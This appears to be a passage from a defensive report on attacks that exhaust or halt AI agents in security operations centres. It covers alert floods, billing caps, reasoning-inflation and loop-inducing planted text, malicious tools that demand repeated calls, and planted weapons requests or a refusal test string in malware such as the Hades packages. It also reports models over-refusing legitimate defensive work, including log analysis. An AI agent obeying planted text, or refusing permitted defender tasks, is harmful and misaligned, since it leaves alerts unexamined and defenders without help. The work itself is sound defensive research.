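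Google has changed its limit several times. During a free trial that was due to run from April to June 2026, it allowed 10 or 20 investigations an hour, depending on the customer's subscription. According to Google's *Participate in the Agentic SOC trial*, it later extended the trial to 31 August and set the limit at 10 an hour for everyone, with at most five automatic. At five an hour, a SOC with 400 alerts an hour would have had one in 80 investigated automatically.

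Since then, customers have paid in "Security Tokens", Google's unit for measuring what its security agents consume. The more expensive subscriptions include a daily allowance, but the basic Enterprise subscription does not. The number of investigations the allowance covers depends on the customer's data, so a SOC has to measure its own consumption to know how large a flood of alerts it could withstand.

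Microsoft measures use of Security Copilot, which includes a chat assistant and agents, in "security compute units". Customers typically buy a number of units for each hour and can add "overage" units for busy periods. When both run out, analysts see an error message and can't submit more requests until the next hour, according to Microsoft's *Manage security compute unit usage in Security Copilot*. An administrator can buy more units, but they can take up to 30 minutes to become available. Microsoft also stops any agent run that reaches 30 minutes.

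Resolve AI's *Limits* covers a similar product, an agent that investigates faults in software systems. The agent's limits are designed for "alert storms", in which one fault sets off many alerts. Quick triages and deep investigations have separate limits, so a burst of minor alerts can't use up the capacity for serious ones.

| Product | Allowance | When it refills | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
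| Google triage agent, included tokens | 10, 20 or 60 million tokens, depending on the size of the contract | Daily, at 00:00 UTC | No new runs start unless the customer has paid tokens; current runs finish |
| Microsoft Security Copilot, purchased units | As many units as the customer buys, plus optional overage | At the start of each clock hour | Requests stop |
| Microsoft Security Copilot, units included with Microsoft 365 E5 | 400 units per 1,000 user licences | Monthly | Microsoft throttles requests |
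| Resolve AI | 250 triages and 30 deep investigations an hour; 750 and 100 a day | Hourly and daily | Automatic investigations stop; enterprise customers can still start them by hand |

The time an allowance takes to refill largely determines how long an outage can last. If a flood uses up an hourly allowance, the SOC loses less than an hour of service. A daily allowance is more dangerous. With Resolve AI's default limits, for example, three hours of triage at the maximum rate use up the day's allowance, and automatic triage could then be off for up to 21 hours.

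A monthly allowance can be worse still. A company with 5,000 Microsoft 365 E5 licences receives 2,000 units a month. Microsoft assumes in one of its billing examples that summarising an incident uses half a unit. At that rate, 2,000 extra summaries in an hour would use 1,000 units, half the month's supply. Licensing consultancy SAMexpert's *Security Copilot Licensing Guide* notes that these customers cannot yet buy overage beyond the included units, so throttling could continue until the next month begins.

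### Late alerts and unexamined alerts

An overloaded pipeline can let the queue grow, or it can leave the excess alerts unexamined. In the ten-worker example, every alert in the queue eventually gets a verdict, but thousands are late. Without a queue, a pipeline with the same capacity skips any alert it can't start at once, so it examines 600 of the 2,400 alerts that arrive during the hour of the flood. If the flood is evenly mixed with the ordinary alerts, a real attack has a one in four chance of being examined, and about 300 of the hour's 400 ordinary alerts are never investigated. An hour later the pipeline is running normally, with no backlog.

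If the pipeline skips alerts during a flood, new alerts get fast verdicts as soon as the flood ends instead of waiting hours behind old phishing reports. This may be the better choice for a SOC whose alerts lose their value quickly. But the SOC has to know which alerts the pipeline skipped, and that is harder than noticing a queue.

Analysts soon notice a growing queue because verdicts arrive late. Skipped alerts are harder to notice because they delay nothing, so the speed figures stay normal. A dashboard that counts completed investigations even shows a record number for the hour. In the list of alerts, a skipped alert may look the same as one the SOC chose not to investigate.

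Failures are also easier to miss when no analyst made the request. An analyst who types a question into Security Copilot sees the error message immediately. When an agent starts automatically at 3 a.m. and fails with the error "Throttled", someone has to be monitoring its runs to find out. The simplest safeguard is to compare, hour by hour, the number of alerts that should have been investigated with the number that received a verdict. In the flood above, those numbers would be 2,400 and 600.

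Delayed alerts can also go unexamined. A tired analyst who finds 1,800 old phishing reports on a Monday morning may close them all at once. If one of them reports the real attack, the analyst will miss it even though the queue kept the report.

### Running up the bill

A customer can avoid running out of capacity by agreeing to pay for whatever the agents use, but a flood of alerts then increases the bill. MITRE's *Excessive Queries*, another entry in the ATLAS catalogue, describes attackers who raise an AI system's operating costs by sending it large numbers of requests, which can be normal and simple. They exploit pay-per-use billing and autoscaling, in which a service automatically adds computing power as demand grows.

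Microsoft lets customers cap overage or leave it unlimited. SAMexpert puts the price of an overage unit at $6, compared with $4 for a unit bought in advance. If each of the 2,000 extra reports triggered one summary that used half a unit, the flood would use 1,000 units and cost about $6,000 in an hour. Microsoft gives the half-unit figure only as an illustration, and a full investigation by an agent may well use more.

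A cap on overage limits the bill, but a flood of alerts can then cause an outage again. In Microsoft's example, a company buys four units an hour and allows up to six more as overage. Its maximum bill at SAMexpert's prices is $52 an hour, but ten units cover only 20 summaries. After that, Security Copilot rejects every request until the next hour, including requests about a real attack. The cap therefore has to be high enough to cover the SOC's essential investigations, and someone has to be able to raise it quickly.

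Google's billing can hide the cost for longer. Its agents use the included daily tokens first, then the tokens the customer bought for the year, and only then incur overage charges. Google lets administrators set a daily limit on paid tokens. Without one, a flood in January could use tokens meant for the autumn, and the first extra charge might not appear until months later. Google also builds limits into each agent to stop runaway loops, but these don't help against a flood of short, normal investigations. A SOC that tracks token use by the hour would notice the flood the same day.

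## How can a single document or tool make an agent run far too long?

As the ten-worker example showed, a flood of alerts can overload a pipeline, but so can a much smaller number of very long cases, and an attacker can make cases long on purpose.

Researchers have demonstrated three ways to prolong an agent's run. An attacker can give the agent a hard problem to think about, mislead it about whether it has finished, or control a tool that keeps it making calls. In a SOC, these attacks might arrive by the following routes:

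| Method | What the attacker has to control | Possible route into a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning inflation | A document or web page that the agent reads | A reported email with a link that the agent opens |
| Misleading the agent about whether it has finished | Text that the agent reads during its work, or a tool's description | A log entry that records a username or web request |
| Prolonged tool use | A tool's description and replies | A third-party enrichment tool, which adds background such as an IP address's reputation |

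The evidence for these routes is indirect because the studies below tested agents that shopped, handled email, answered research questions, queried a database or did office work, rather than SOC agents. One study did include a log-summarising task.

### Reasoning inflation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they write more when a problem is hard. Reasoning inflation attacks exploit this to make a model produce far more reasoning than its task needs. The attacker adds a difficult, irrelevant problem to something the model will read, and the model works on it before returning to its real task.

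Kumar and colleagues introduced one version, OverThink, in 2025. It places decoy problems in documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, and the final answer stays correct, according to *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). ReasoningBomb (Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses short prompts that set off very long reasoning, according to *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can rarely send a SOC agent a prompt, as ReasoningBomb requires, but they can easily send it a document, so OverThink is the closer model for an attack on a SOC.

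Zhou and colleagues reproduced OverThink on six models to compare it with their own attack. They put the decoy in the user's question because their tests did not involve retrieved documents. The models' output grew by a factor of 1.5 to 34, depending on the model and the set of questions, and averaged about 13,000 tokens per question in the worst case. Operators can limit how long a single inflated reply gets, and the limit in these tests was 16,384 tokens, but an agent writes many replies in the course of a case.

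*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) applied reasoning inflation to agents. A short piece of planted text leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and encourages the agent to keep reasoning at length afterwards. The agent carries its whole history into each new step, so a page it read once can slow every later step.

The researchers tested agents that shopped on a simulated website, handled email or ran operating-system commands, with 50 tasks in each setting. Once an agent had opened the attacker's page, its tasks took about ten times as long:

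| Model | Shopping | Email | Operating system | Increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 → 170 seconds | 17 → 182 seconds | 20 → 200 seconds | 5.1 to 5.7 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 → 325 seconds | 30 → 335 seconds | 38 → 360 seconds | 9.7 to 10.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 → 310 seconds | 28 → 320 seconds | 34 → 345 seconds | 9.1 to 10.0 times |

These models are all old now. The two larger ones produced more extra reasoning than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results don't suggest that more capable models resist the attack better.

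The times in the table exclude failed attacks. The whole attack worked in 76 to 87 per cent of cases on the two larger models, where the researchers had full access to the model's internal workings. An attacker could have the same access if the SOC used a model with public weights and the attacker knew which one. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the researchers could use only through its ordinary interface, the attack worked in 30 to 48 per cent of cases.

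Li and colleagues also tailored each attack to a single task by running the agent on that task many times. When they reused an attack on other tasks for the same agent, its success rate on the Llama model fell to 24–31 per cent. Moving an attack from the shopping agent to the email or operating-system agent gave similar results. An outsider who cannot run a copy of a SOC's agent would probably get success rates closer to these, or lower.

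Even so, a low success rate can be enough, because emails cost little to send. The reused attacks that worked on the Llama model still increased its reasoning six- to eightfold. Suppose a quarter of an attacker's emails each took seven minutes to investigate, and the rest took the usual one minute. About 80 emails an hour would then fill the ten-worker pipeline's spare capacity, compared with 200 ordinary ones. That reduction helps the attacker, but it is much smaller than the tenfold slowdown suggests. The main advantage may be that 80 reports an hour attract less attention than 200.

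The agent's tools also affect the risk. The shopping agent was the easiest to attack and the operating-system agent the hardest. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the operating-system agent's stricter tools and shorter tasks. A SOC agent that cannot open web pages is not exposed to OTora's route. But an agent that investigates phishing often has a good reason to follow a link, and the email itself could contain a decoy problem.

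### Why a correct answer hides the attack

In the OTora tests, the agents were about as accurate under attack as normally. On shopping tasks, for example, the Llama model scored 95 per cent without the attack and 96.1 per cent with it. Samples of 50 tasks are too small to rule out a drop of several percentage points, but the attack clearly did not make the agents much less accurate.

A SOC would therefore see nothing wrong in the case file. The agent would correctly label the attacker's email as phishing and write a sensible report, and an analyst spot-checking verdicts would agree with the label. Alarms for errors, refusals or forbidden actions would not go off. The attacker loses little when the email is identified, because its purpose was to occupy a worker while other alerts waited.

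The only visible signs would be a long running time and high token use. Difficult investigations produce the same signs, so the limits that Li and colleagues tried as a defence also cut off legitimate tasks. Comparing a case with others of its type may help, because a seven-minute investigation is more suspicious for a crude phishing email than for a possible intrusion across several servers.

Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent still completed its task. They treated an early failure as a win for the defender because the agent then stops using resources. But an attacker targeting a SOC might accept either outcome, since an agent that fails may leave the alert without a verdict. The reported success rates could therefore understate how often such an attack would do harm.

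### Making an agent think it has not finished

An agent's model decides when the task is complete, and it bases this judgement on everything in the conversation, including text from outside sources. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied planted text that distorts this judgement, for example by misleading the agent about how much work remains or how much checking the task requires. The agent then keeps working after it has what it needs, and each extra step can be quick and look reasonable.

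The attacker has to know roughly what kind of task the agent performs and place text in at least one source that the agent will read. The attacker does not need to see the agent's instructions or have access to its model. The two requirements are easy to meet in a SOC, because it is no secret that its agents investigate alerts, and its logs contain text from outsiders.

Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The tools were simulated, so a broken website or slow connection could not affect the number of steps. The researchers began with ten fixed types of misleading text, which they adapted to each task. They ran each type on each task five times, or 3,000 runs per model. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal.

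The researchers then built LoopTrap, a program that tailors the text to both the model and the task. It increased the number of steps to 3.57 times normal on average, and to 25 times at most. Token use rose slightly more, to 3.93 times normal on average, probably because each step processes a longer conversation than the one before. If each step took the usual time, the average increase would stretch a one-minute investigation to about three and a half minutes, which is far from an endless loop.

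LoopTrap's success rate of 86 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because an attack only had to double the number of steps to succeed, and the program had up to 60 attempts at each combination of model and task. After each failure, it used the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the text. An outsider who plants text in a SOC's logs can't see that information and would have to practise on a similar agent. That practice might not take long, however, because LoopTrap found a working text for 79 per cent of the combinations within the first quarter of its attempts.

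A model's resistance to the fixed texts poorly predicted its resistance to the tailored ones. Gemini 3 Pro took 1.74 times as many steps with the fixed texts, the third-lowest figure among the eight models, but 4.31 times as many with LoopTrap's tailored texts, the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure rose only from 1.95 to 2.49. A SOC that tests its agent against a list of known malicious texts could therefore overestimate the agent's resistance.

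Tailoring seems to work because agents often recognise generic text as irrelevant. In three case studies with GPT-4o, the agent ignored text unrelated to its question, but took two to four times as many steps when the text mentioned the question's specific subject. This resembles Pasquini and colleagues' earlier finding that a plausible diagnosis fooled agents when standard injection phrases did not. In a SOC, the attacker often causes the alert, and so has a good idea what the agent will investigate.

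Agents were also harder to mislead on tasks where they could check their own answers. Text that posed as an official instruction, for example, made them take 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics.

An agent in a SOC can establish definitively whether a file matches an entry on a list of known malware. It is much harder to establish that an intruder has touched nothing else, because there is always another log to search. Elastic's forensic agent kept overrunning its 12-round cap for much the same reason, even though no attacker was involved. Planted text could exploit this tendency to keep searching, so open-ended investigations are probably more vulnerable than narrow checks.

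More recent models are still affected. Yu and colleagues tried a simple, hand-written version of the LoopTrap method on two office tasks, delivering the text through a tool. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.5 to 4 times as many tool calls as normal, and Qwen3.8-27B made 2 to 10 times as many. In the tenfold case, the agent made 40 calls, as many as the test's limit of 40 rounds would normally allow, so it might have continued longer without the limit. Two tasks are too few to estimate how often the method would work.

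### Agents that keep rewriting a failing program

Some agents write a program that calls all the tools they need, instead of calling them one by one. If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and writes a new version. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on a range of tasks. The code-writing agents were generally faster, used fewer tokens, and could often finish in a single run a task that took an ordinary agent dozens of turns.

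The automatic rewriting can also keep the agent in a loop. Felendler and colleagues set up a test database server and gave one of its tools a description with contradictory instructions, so any program that followed them would fail. Each time its program failed, the agent wrote a new one that followed the same description. It never ran the query the user had asked for. The researchers report consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both old models.

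The paper describes the loop as infinite but does not report how many attempts the agent made or how long it ran. In its design, the agent normally stops after a set number of retries. The length of the loop would then depend on that number and on how long each attempt takes, so with a limit of three retries the attack would be a minor nuisance.

Unlike an agent under reasoning inflation, a code-writing agent trapped in this way produces no answer. A SOC that tracks alerts without verdicts would notice the missing answer fairly easily. The agent would still occupy a worker until something stopped it, and every alert that needed the same tool could also get stuck.

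Contradictory instructions can also affect agents that call tools one at a time. Felendler and colleagues consider code-writing agents more exposed because a person can intervene between the other agents' failed attempts. That difference would matter little in an automated pipeline running overnight with nobody watching.

The attacker has to control a tool's description, which is harder than sending an email. But the same failure could happen by accident. If the supplier of an enrichment tool changed how users log in and left the old instructions in the description, an agent might keep writing programs that follow them. Before connecting a new or updated tool, a SOC can test whether an agent completes a simple task with it.

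### Tools that demand one more call

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Each tool's supplier describes it in ordinary language, and the agent uses that description to decide when and how to use the tool. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to such systems, that the protocol does not check what the description contains. One category in the catalogue covers trapping agents in loops that consume resources, and another includes tools that change their behaviour after a customer has reviewed them. The second matters for a SOC that vets an enrichment tool once and then uses it for years.

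Zhou and colleagues examined how much extra work a malicious tool could make an agent do. Their attacker controls the tool's server but cannot change the user's request, the model or the rest of the agent. When the agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason, the server replies that the job is still in progress and requests another call. It also makes the agent write long, useless text with each call. After a set number of calls, the server returns the genuine result, and the agent can finish its task correctly.

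The researchers tested six models in a simulator on 464 questions from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Each question needed only one tool. Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, normally writing an average of 87 tokens per question but 57,255 under attack. This 658-fold increase is the paper's headline figure for token use. The smallest increase was about 66-fold.

The ratios are large partly because the questions were easy and normally needed few tokens. The totals under attack varied much less, at roughly 57,000 to 90,000 tokens for every model. Suppose a SOC agent normally writes 5,000 tokens per investigation. An extra 60,000 would bring it to 13 times the usual amount, which is far below 658 times but still serious. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would need 20 minutes to write the extra tokens, about as long as the long cases in the earlier queueing examples.

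Depending on the model and the set of questions, between 76 and 96 per cent of the attacks both prolonged the run and ended in a correct answer. Without the attack, the models answered between 84 and 100 per cent of the questions correctly. The models usually still answered correctly under this attack, though less reliably than under OTora.

The extra work also slowed other users of the same computers. Zhou and colleagues ran harmless requests alongside the attacked ones on a server with eight graphics processors. The speed of the harmless requests fell by about half on average, and by 66 per cent in the worst case. One reason is that a model keeps the text it is working on in the processors' memory. The attacks raised the share of that memory in use from typically less than 1 per cent to between 35 and 74 per cent. If a SOC runs its own model, one malicious tool could therefore delay investigations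 that never use it.

Existing safety checks rarely detected the attack. The researchers asked the agent to look for suspicious behaviour in its own work, and used two safety models to review the full record of each run. Each method flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks. These checks mainly look for harmful or off-topic content, whereas the useless text looked like a required part of using the tool. Caps on tokens and tool calls did limit the agent's usage, but the attack generally used most of what they allowed.

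An attacker who wants to do this to a SOC has to run, compromise or impersonate a tool that the SOC already uses. This is hard, and someone with that much control could do more harm, for example by reporting that a malicious address is safe. But the SOC can check a false report against other sources, and the report leaves evidence, whereas a tool that delays the agent and then gives the right answer is easy to mistake for a slow service.

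### When an honest "pending" keeps an agent asking

A tool can prolong a run even if everything it reports is true. For example, an agent may have to confirm that a process has finished before the agent can stop. It checks the status, learns that the process is still pending, and checks again. If new work keeps arriving, the process may never finish, and the agent may keep checking without making progress, even though each check is reasonable.

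Yu and colleagues designed an attack on companies that sell software with built-in agents. The attacker is a customer who pays a flat subscription and wants to run up the company's bill for model use. The customer supplies a status tool and asks the agent to confirm that some process has finished before the agent stops. Neither the tool nor the request looks harmful alone. A similar attack might work against a company that runs SOC agents for many customers and lets them connect their own tools.

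In one test, an agent had to create a channel in a workplace chat system and post a message. The attacker's version of the request also asked it to make sure that the staff directory had finished synchronising. The simulated directory received a new update every three seconds but needed four seconds to process each one, so the backlog could only grow.

The researchers varied one condition at a time, using Qwen3.8-27B and a limit of 40 rounds. These were the median results:

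| Condition | Total tool calls | Status checks | Stopped by the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, with the status tool available | 4 | 0 | No |
| Added request to confirm, no new updates | 5 | 1 | No |
| Added request, ten updates and then no more | 37 | 33 | No |
| Added request, updates stop after 45 seconds | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Added request, continuous updates | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Added request, but the tool ignores updates that arrive after the first check | 22 | 18 | No |

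The agent got stuck only when the tool, the added request and a steady flow of directory updates were all present. Without the request, the agent had no reason to use the tool, and the request was harmless as long as the directory was quiet. This makes the problem difficult to find in a review. A SOC that tried such a tool on a quiet test system would see it report "complete" straight away.

With a limit of 200 rounds instead of 40, the same kind of task went from 5 calls to 200 in all three repetitions. The limit determined the size of that increase, so a higher limit might have led to even more calls. The agent still created the channel and posted the message each time.

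The largest increase in the study was 93.88-fold. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 app requests to a median of 2,722.5 on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to use simulated everyday apps. The agent could take only 60 steps, but one step can run code that makes many requests, and the steps must have averaged at least 45 requests each. A SOC that limits an agent's steps therefore also needs to limit the requests its code can send, or a single case could overload the log server.

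Both figures come from tasks and attacks that the researchers selected, and some of their results use the highest count from several runs. Across five sets of office tasks, the average increase was 10.3-fold (a geometric mean, which gives extreme ratios less weight). It ranged from about 4-fold for Claude Sonnet 5 to 19-fold for Qwen3.8-27B. These averages also come from selected cases, so they show what a prepared attacker might achieve but are a poor guide to a typical run.

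Two of the tests were fairly close to SOC work. In one, an agent summarised log files, which normally took 22 to 30 seconds. Under attack, it took 332 seconds with Qwen3.8-27B and about 1,200 seconds with each of the other three models. Those three runs reached the researchers' 900-second timeout, then spent the remaining time handling it. A worker can therefore stay busy well past its nominal time limit.

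The other test used IT help-desk tasks. Two models went from about 8 tool calls to 200, the maximum number of steps. The other two went from 6 calls to 16 and 22. The models differed so widely that a SOC probably cannot safely apply these results to its own agent without testing it.

In most of the tests, the attacker wrote part of the agent's request, which an outsider normally cannot do in a SOC. But in some customer-support tasks, the researchers did not change the request and relied only on the tool's description, and the number of calls still rose from 4–6 to 33–114. This version of the attack is more relevant to a SOC because the supplier of an enrichment tool writes its description. However, a description alone does not always work. In the directory test, the agent never used the status tool without the added request.

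Software that scans tools for malicious content was little help. Five commercial or open methods flagged none of the 22 attack tools, and four research methods each flagged between zero and six. The scanners had little to find because the tools worked as described and returned accurate information.

The problem may not be obvious from the bill either. In a comparison of two tasks, the attack increased the median number of tokens 8.7-fold, largely because the agent resent the same conversation to the model with every check. Providers often charge less for repeated text because they can reuse earlier processing, and Yu and colleagues estimate that the increase would be only about 1.6-fold without the repeated text. The worker is still occupied the whole time.

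A SOC's own instructions to an agent could let an attacker keep it running far too long. Suppose the agent must confirm that all the logs from a laptop have arrived before it gives a verdict. An intruder on that laptop could run a program that constantly creates log entries, so that some are always still on their way. The intruder would not need to control a tool or plant any text. This example is an inference from the directory test, and Yu and colleagues did not try it.

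The last row of the table points to a partial remedy. When the tool counted only the updates that existed at the first check, the agent made 22 calls instead of 40 and stopped normally. The SOC could tell its agent to wait only for logs created before the alert. New entries would no longer delay the verdict, but the agent would still need a limit in case the older ones never arrived.

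## How can planted text make an agent refuse or stop early?

Planted text can also make an agent end an investigation early. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons, and an attacker can put such a request in a file that a security agent has to read. If the agent stops there, the alert gets no verdict. The agent stops within seconds, so the attack uses almost no worker time, but a pipeline that treats a missing verdict as benign will close the alert.

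Sometimes the model itself refuses a planted request because of its training. In other cases, a separate program that checks the model's input and output, called a guardrail or safety classifier, cuts off the reply when it detects a forbidden subject. A more capable model may recognise the planted request as a trick, but this doesn't help if the classifier stops the reply first.

### The Hades packages

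In June 2026 the software security company Socket found a wave of malicious packages on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. The campaign, called Hades, belonged to the Shai-Hulud malware family. In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Socket counts 60 malicious files from 37 packages. Some packages were tampered versions of real research tools, and others had names similar to those of popular ones. They stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers.

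The main malicious file began with a long comment, which computers skip when they run a program. The comment contained fake instructions to a language model and, according to SC Media, a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. Socket's researchers believe the attackers wanted AI scanners to refuse before reaching the malicious code.

According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, another security company, StepSecurity, described planted text that instead contained instructions to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both accounts could be true, since one file can contain both kinds of text and the campaign used many files. Zscaler lists the false "clean" verdict as the observed attack and a safety refusal as a second way the same scanners can fail.

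Conventional analysis still worked. Socket says the comment does not affect methods such as matching known patterns, looking for unusually random data, and watching what the code does when it runs. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, points out that the warning signs in a related sample included a package that supposedly held only type definitions (descriptions of data, with nothing to run) but started a program when installed. Running the code in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, is less certain to work. Tom's Hardware reports in *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that the malware could wipe itself if it detected one.

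At least one espionage group has used the same trick. ESET, a security company, found a decoy request about nuclear weapons in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install more malware.

### How often the trick works

Nobody has published a success rate for this trick against working security pipelines. Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, came closest by giving one Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

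| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every setup tried, including a coding agent | Blocked |
| Gemini | Through its programming interface (API) | Blocked |
| Gemini | In its chatbot | Caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Various | Caught the malware |

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the models begin to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the answer with a refusal, so the planted text had not misled them. The Gemini results show that a SOC can't rely on a test in a chatbot if its pipeline uses the API. But Cohen tested only one file and expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

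An earlier set of tests had the opposite result. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 program files containing several kinds of irrelevant text, including strings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In all seven tests, the model recognised the text as unused code or an attempted prompt injection. The model did refuse in all three runs with readable functions that behaved like malware, and in all five runs that asked about a harmless file in security terms. The refusals over a harmless file are a problem for a SOC, because its agents always work in security terms. However, the study detected refusals mainly by keywords such as "malware", which can't always distinguish a refusal from a warning.

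The two sets of tests used different files and probably different safeguards. Anthropic has since said that it gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those for earlier models, accepting that they would block harmless requests more often. A newer model can therefore be easier to stop in this way even if it understands malware better.

### Claude's test string

Until 2026, an attacker could stop Claude with a test string that Anthropic had published, a fixed sequence of characters that made its models refuse every time. The string let developers check that their software handled refusals properly without having to write forbidden content, but anyone could also put it in a document, a web form or a log entry. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists a report of malware that used the string, and notes that Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May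 2026.

The string was more reliable than weapons-related text because it didn't depend on a classifier's judgement. Olejnik explains in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that it could stop an agent before its first tool call, so the pipeline collected no evidence. But a fixed string is also easy to filter out, whereas attackers can keep rewording a request about weapons.

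One planted string could cause many refusals because each model call includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose the agent opens a log containing the string. The next call includes the log, and the model service refuses it. If the software then prompts the agent to continue or sends an unrelated question, the service refuses again because the log is still in the conversation. Restarting the agent doesn't help if the software reloads the saved conversation.

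Disabling the string did not solve the problem, because any text that triggers the classifier can remain in the conversation history. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still warns that refusals will continue until developers reset the conversation.

In a SOC, a refusal could also spread between agents. If one of Elastic's specialised agents quotes the planted text as evidence in the shared case, the Final Review agent may refuse the whole case. An agent that searches past cases could retrieve the same text months later.

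### Earlier research on provoking refusals

Researchers had studied this kind of attack for about two years before Hades, mostly on systems that answer questions by first searching a collection of documents. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added one "blocker" document to such a collection, which made the system decline to answer a particular question, supposedly because it lacked information or because an answer would be unsafe. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable. The attacker had to know the exact question and try many versions of the document against the system, which an outsider usually can't do with a SOC's system.

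Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, instead used plain requests for forbidden information, much as the Hades attackers later did. With GPT-4, the attack blocked answers to 79 per cent of the targeted questions in one collection but only about 25 per cent in each of two others. The first collection had harder questions. The system had failed to answer 43 per cent of them even before the attack, and the researchers left those out of the results. An agent may similarly be easiest to stop on cases where the evidence is already thin.

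A separate guardrail model can be even easier to trigger. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found harmless-looking text of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model with public weights, block more than 97 per cent of ordinary requests. They had full access to the guardrail's internal workings and assumed an attacker who could change the template for the user's requests. An attacker who only supplies a file has less control, so the figure is close to a worst case.

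These studies show that the method can work, but all of the models they tested are old, so their percentages are poor estimates for a current SOC agent. Attackers also don't need to get a document to the top of a search, as they did in these studies, because a SOC agent has to open the suspicious file anyway.

### When safeguards block real defensive work

A guardrail can stop a SOC agent even when nobody has planted text, because evidence from a real attack can look like a request for help with an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams defend computers against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, although all were legitimate. The refusal rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening (making a computer harder to attack), 34.3 per cent for malware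 analysis and zero for log analysis.

The study counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer than these figures suggest. It also used models from 2024. When students mentioned that they were authorised defenders, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests. The rate fell to 13.7 per cent when the researchers removed those claims from the same requests. Attackers often make such claims too, which may be why the claims increased refusals. Many SOC agents have a similar statement in their standing instructions, and a SOC can easily test its effect on its own agents.

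A more recent case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Campbell and colleagues' models never refused log analysis, so the content of the logs evidently matters more than the name of the task.

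AI companies have begun to make exceptions for defenders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* stated that anyone could use its generally available models to triage security alerts, but that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Security teams can apply for access with fewer interruptions. Anthropic aims to decide within seven business days, so a team has to apply before an incident. Vendors of security products built on Claude could not yet apply for those products, which leaves out SOCs that buy their agents from these vendors.

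Even approved access may not stop the Hades trick, because the programme relaxes safeguards on cybersecurity work and the planted text concerned biological and nuclear weapons. A SOC with this access would need to test whether such text still stops its agent.

### What the pipeline receives when a model stops

Models also stop early for ordinary reasons. A reply can reach its length limit halfway through, or the conversation can fill the context window. The agent may finish normally but leave out the verdict, or write it in a form the next program can't read.

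An attacker can also cause some of these stops. ESET describes a malicious JavaScript package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious code. Some tools shorten files that are too long, which can be worse than failing because the agent then returns a confident verdict on the harmless part, and nothing indicates that it did not read the rest.

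Anthropic's documentation shows why a pipeline can miss these failures:

| What happened | What the software receives |
|---|---|
| The model finished normally | A successful response with a code for a normal ending |
| A safety classifier stopped the reply | A successful response with the code "refusal", sometimes after part of an answer |
| The model itself declined | A successful response containing ordinary text |
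| The reply reached its length limit | A successful response with a code for truncation |
| The conversation filled the context window | A successful response with a code for a full context |
| The request failed a validation check | An error |

A count of errors would include only the last row. A refused request in a batch (a group of requests that the service processes together) even has the status "succeeded", because the service responded correctly. The SOC still has no verdict.

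The software therefore has to check the code before it reads the reply. This order matters in a design such as Elastic's, where the agent puts its verdict on the first line. If a classifier interrupts the reply after that line, a program that searches for a verdict without checking the code will find one and may act on an unfinished analysis.

The code isn't enough to detect a refusal by the model itself, because that response looks like any other completed reply. The pipeline can catch these refusals by requiring a verdict in a fixed format and treating anything else as incomplete. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is less reliable, since models word their refusals in many ways.

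### One malware alert with three outcomes

Suppose a developer installs a Hades package and a detection rule raises an alert. The agent opens the package's main file, a classifier stops the reply, and the pipeline receives a refusal. The result now depends on how the pipeline records it:

| Recorded as | What the pipeline does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No threat found | Closes the alert | The malware goes on stealing access keys |
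| Temporary error | Sends the same conversation again | The model refuses every time, and the worker stays busy |
| Assessment incomplete | Keeps the alert open and sends the file to conventional analysis | The analysis finds the malware, and the planted text is further evidence |

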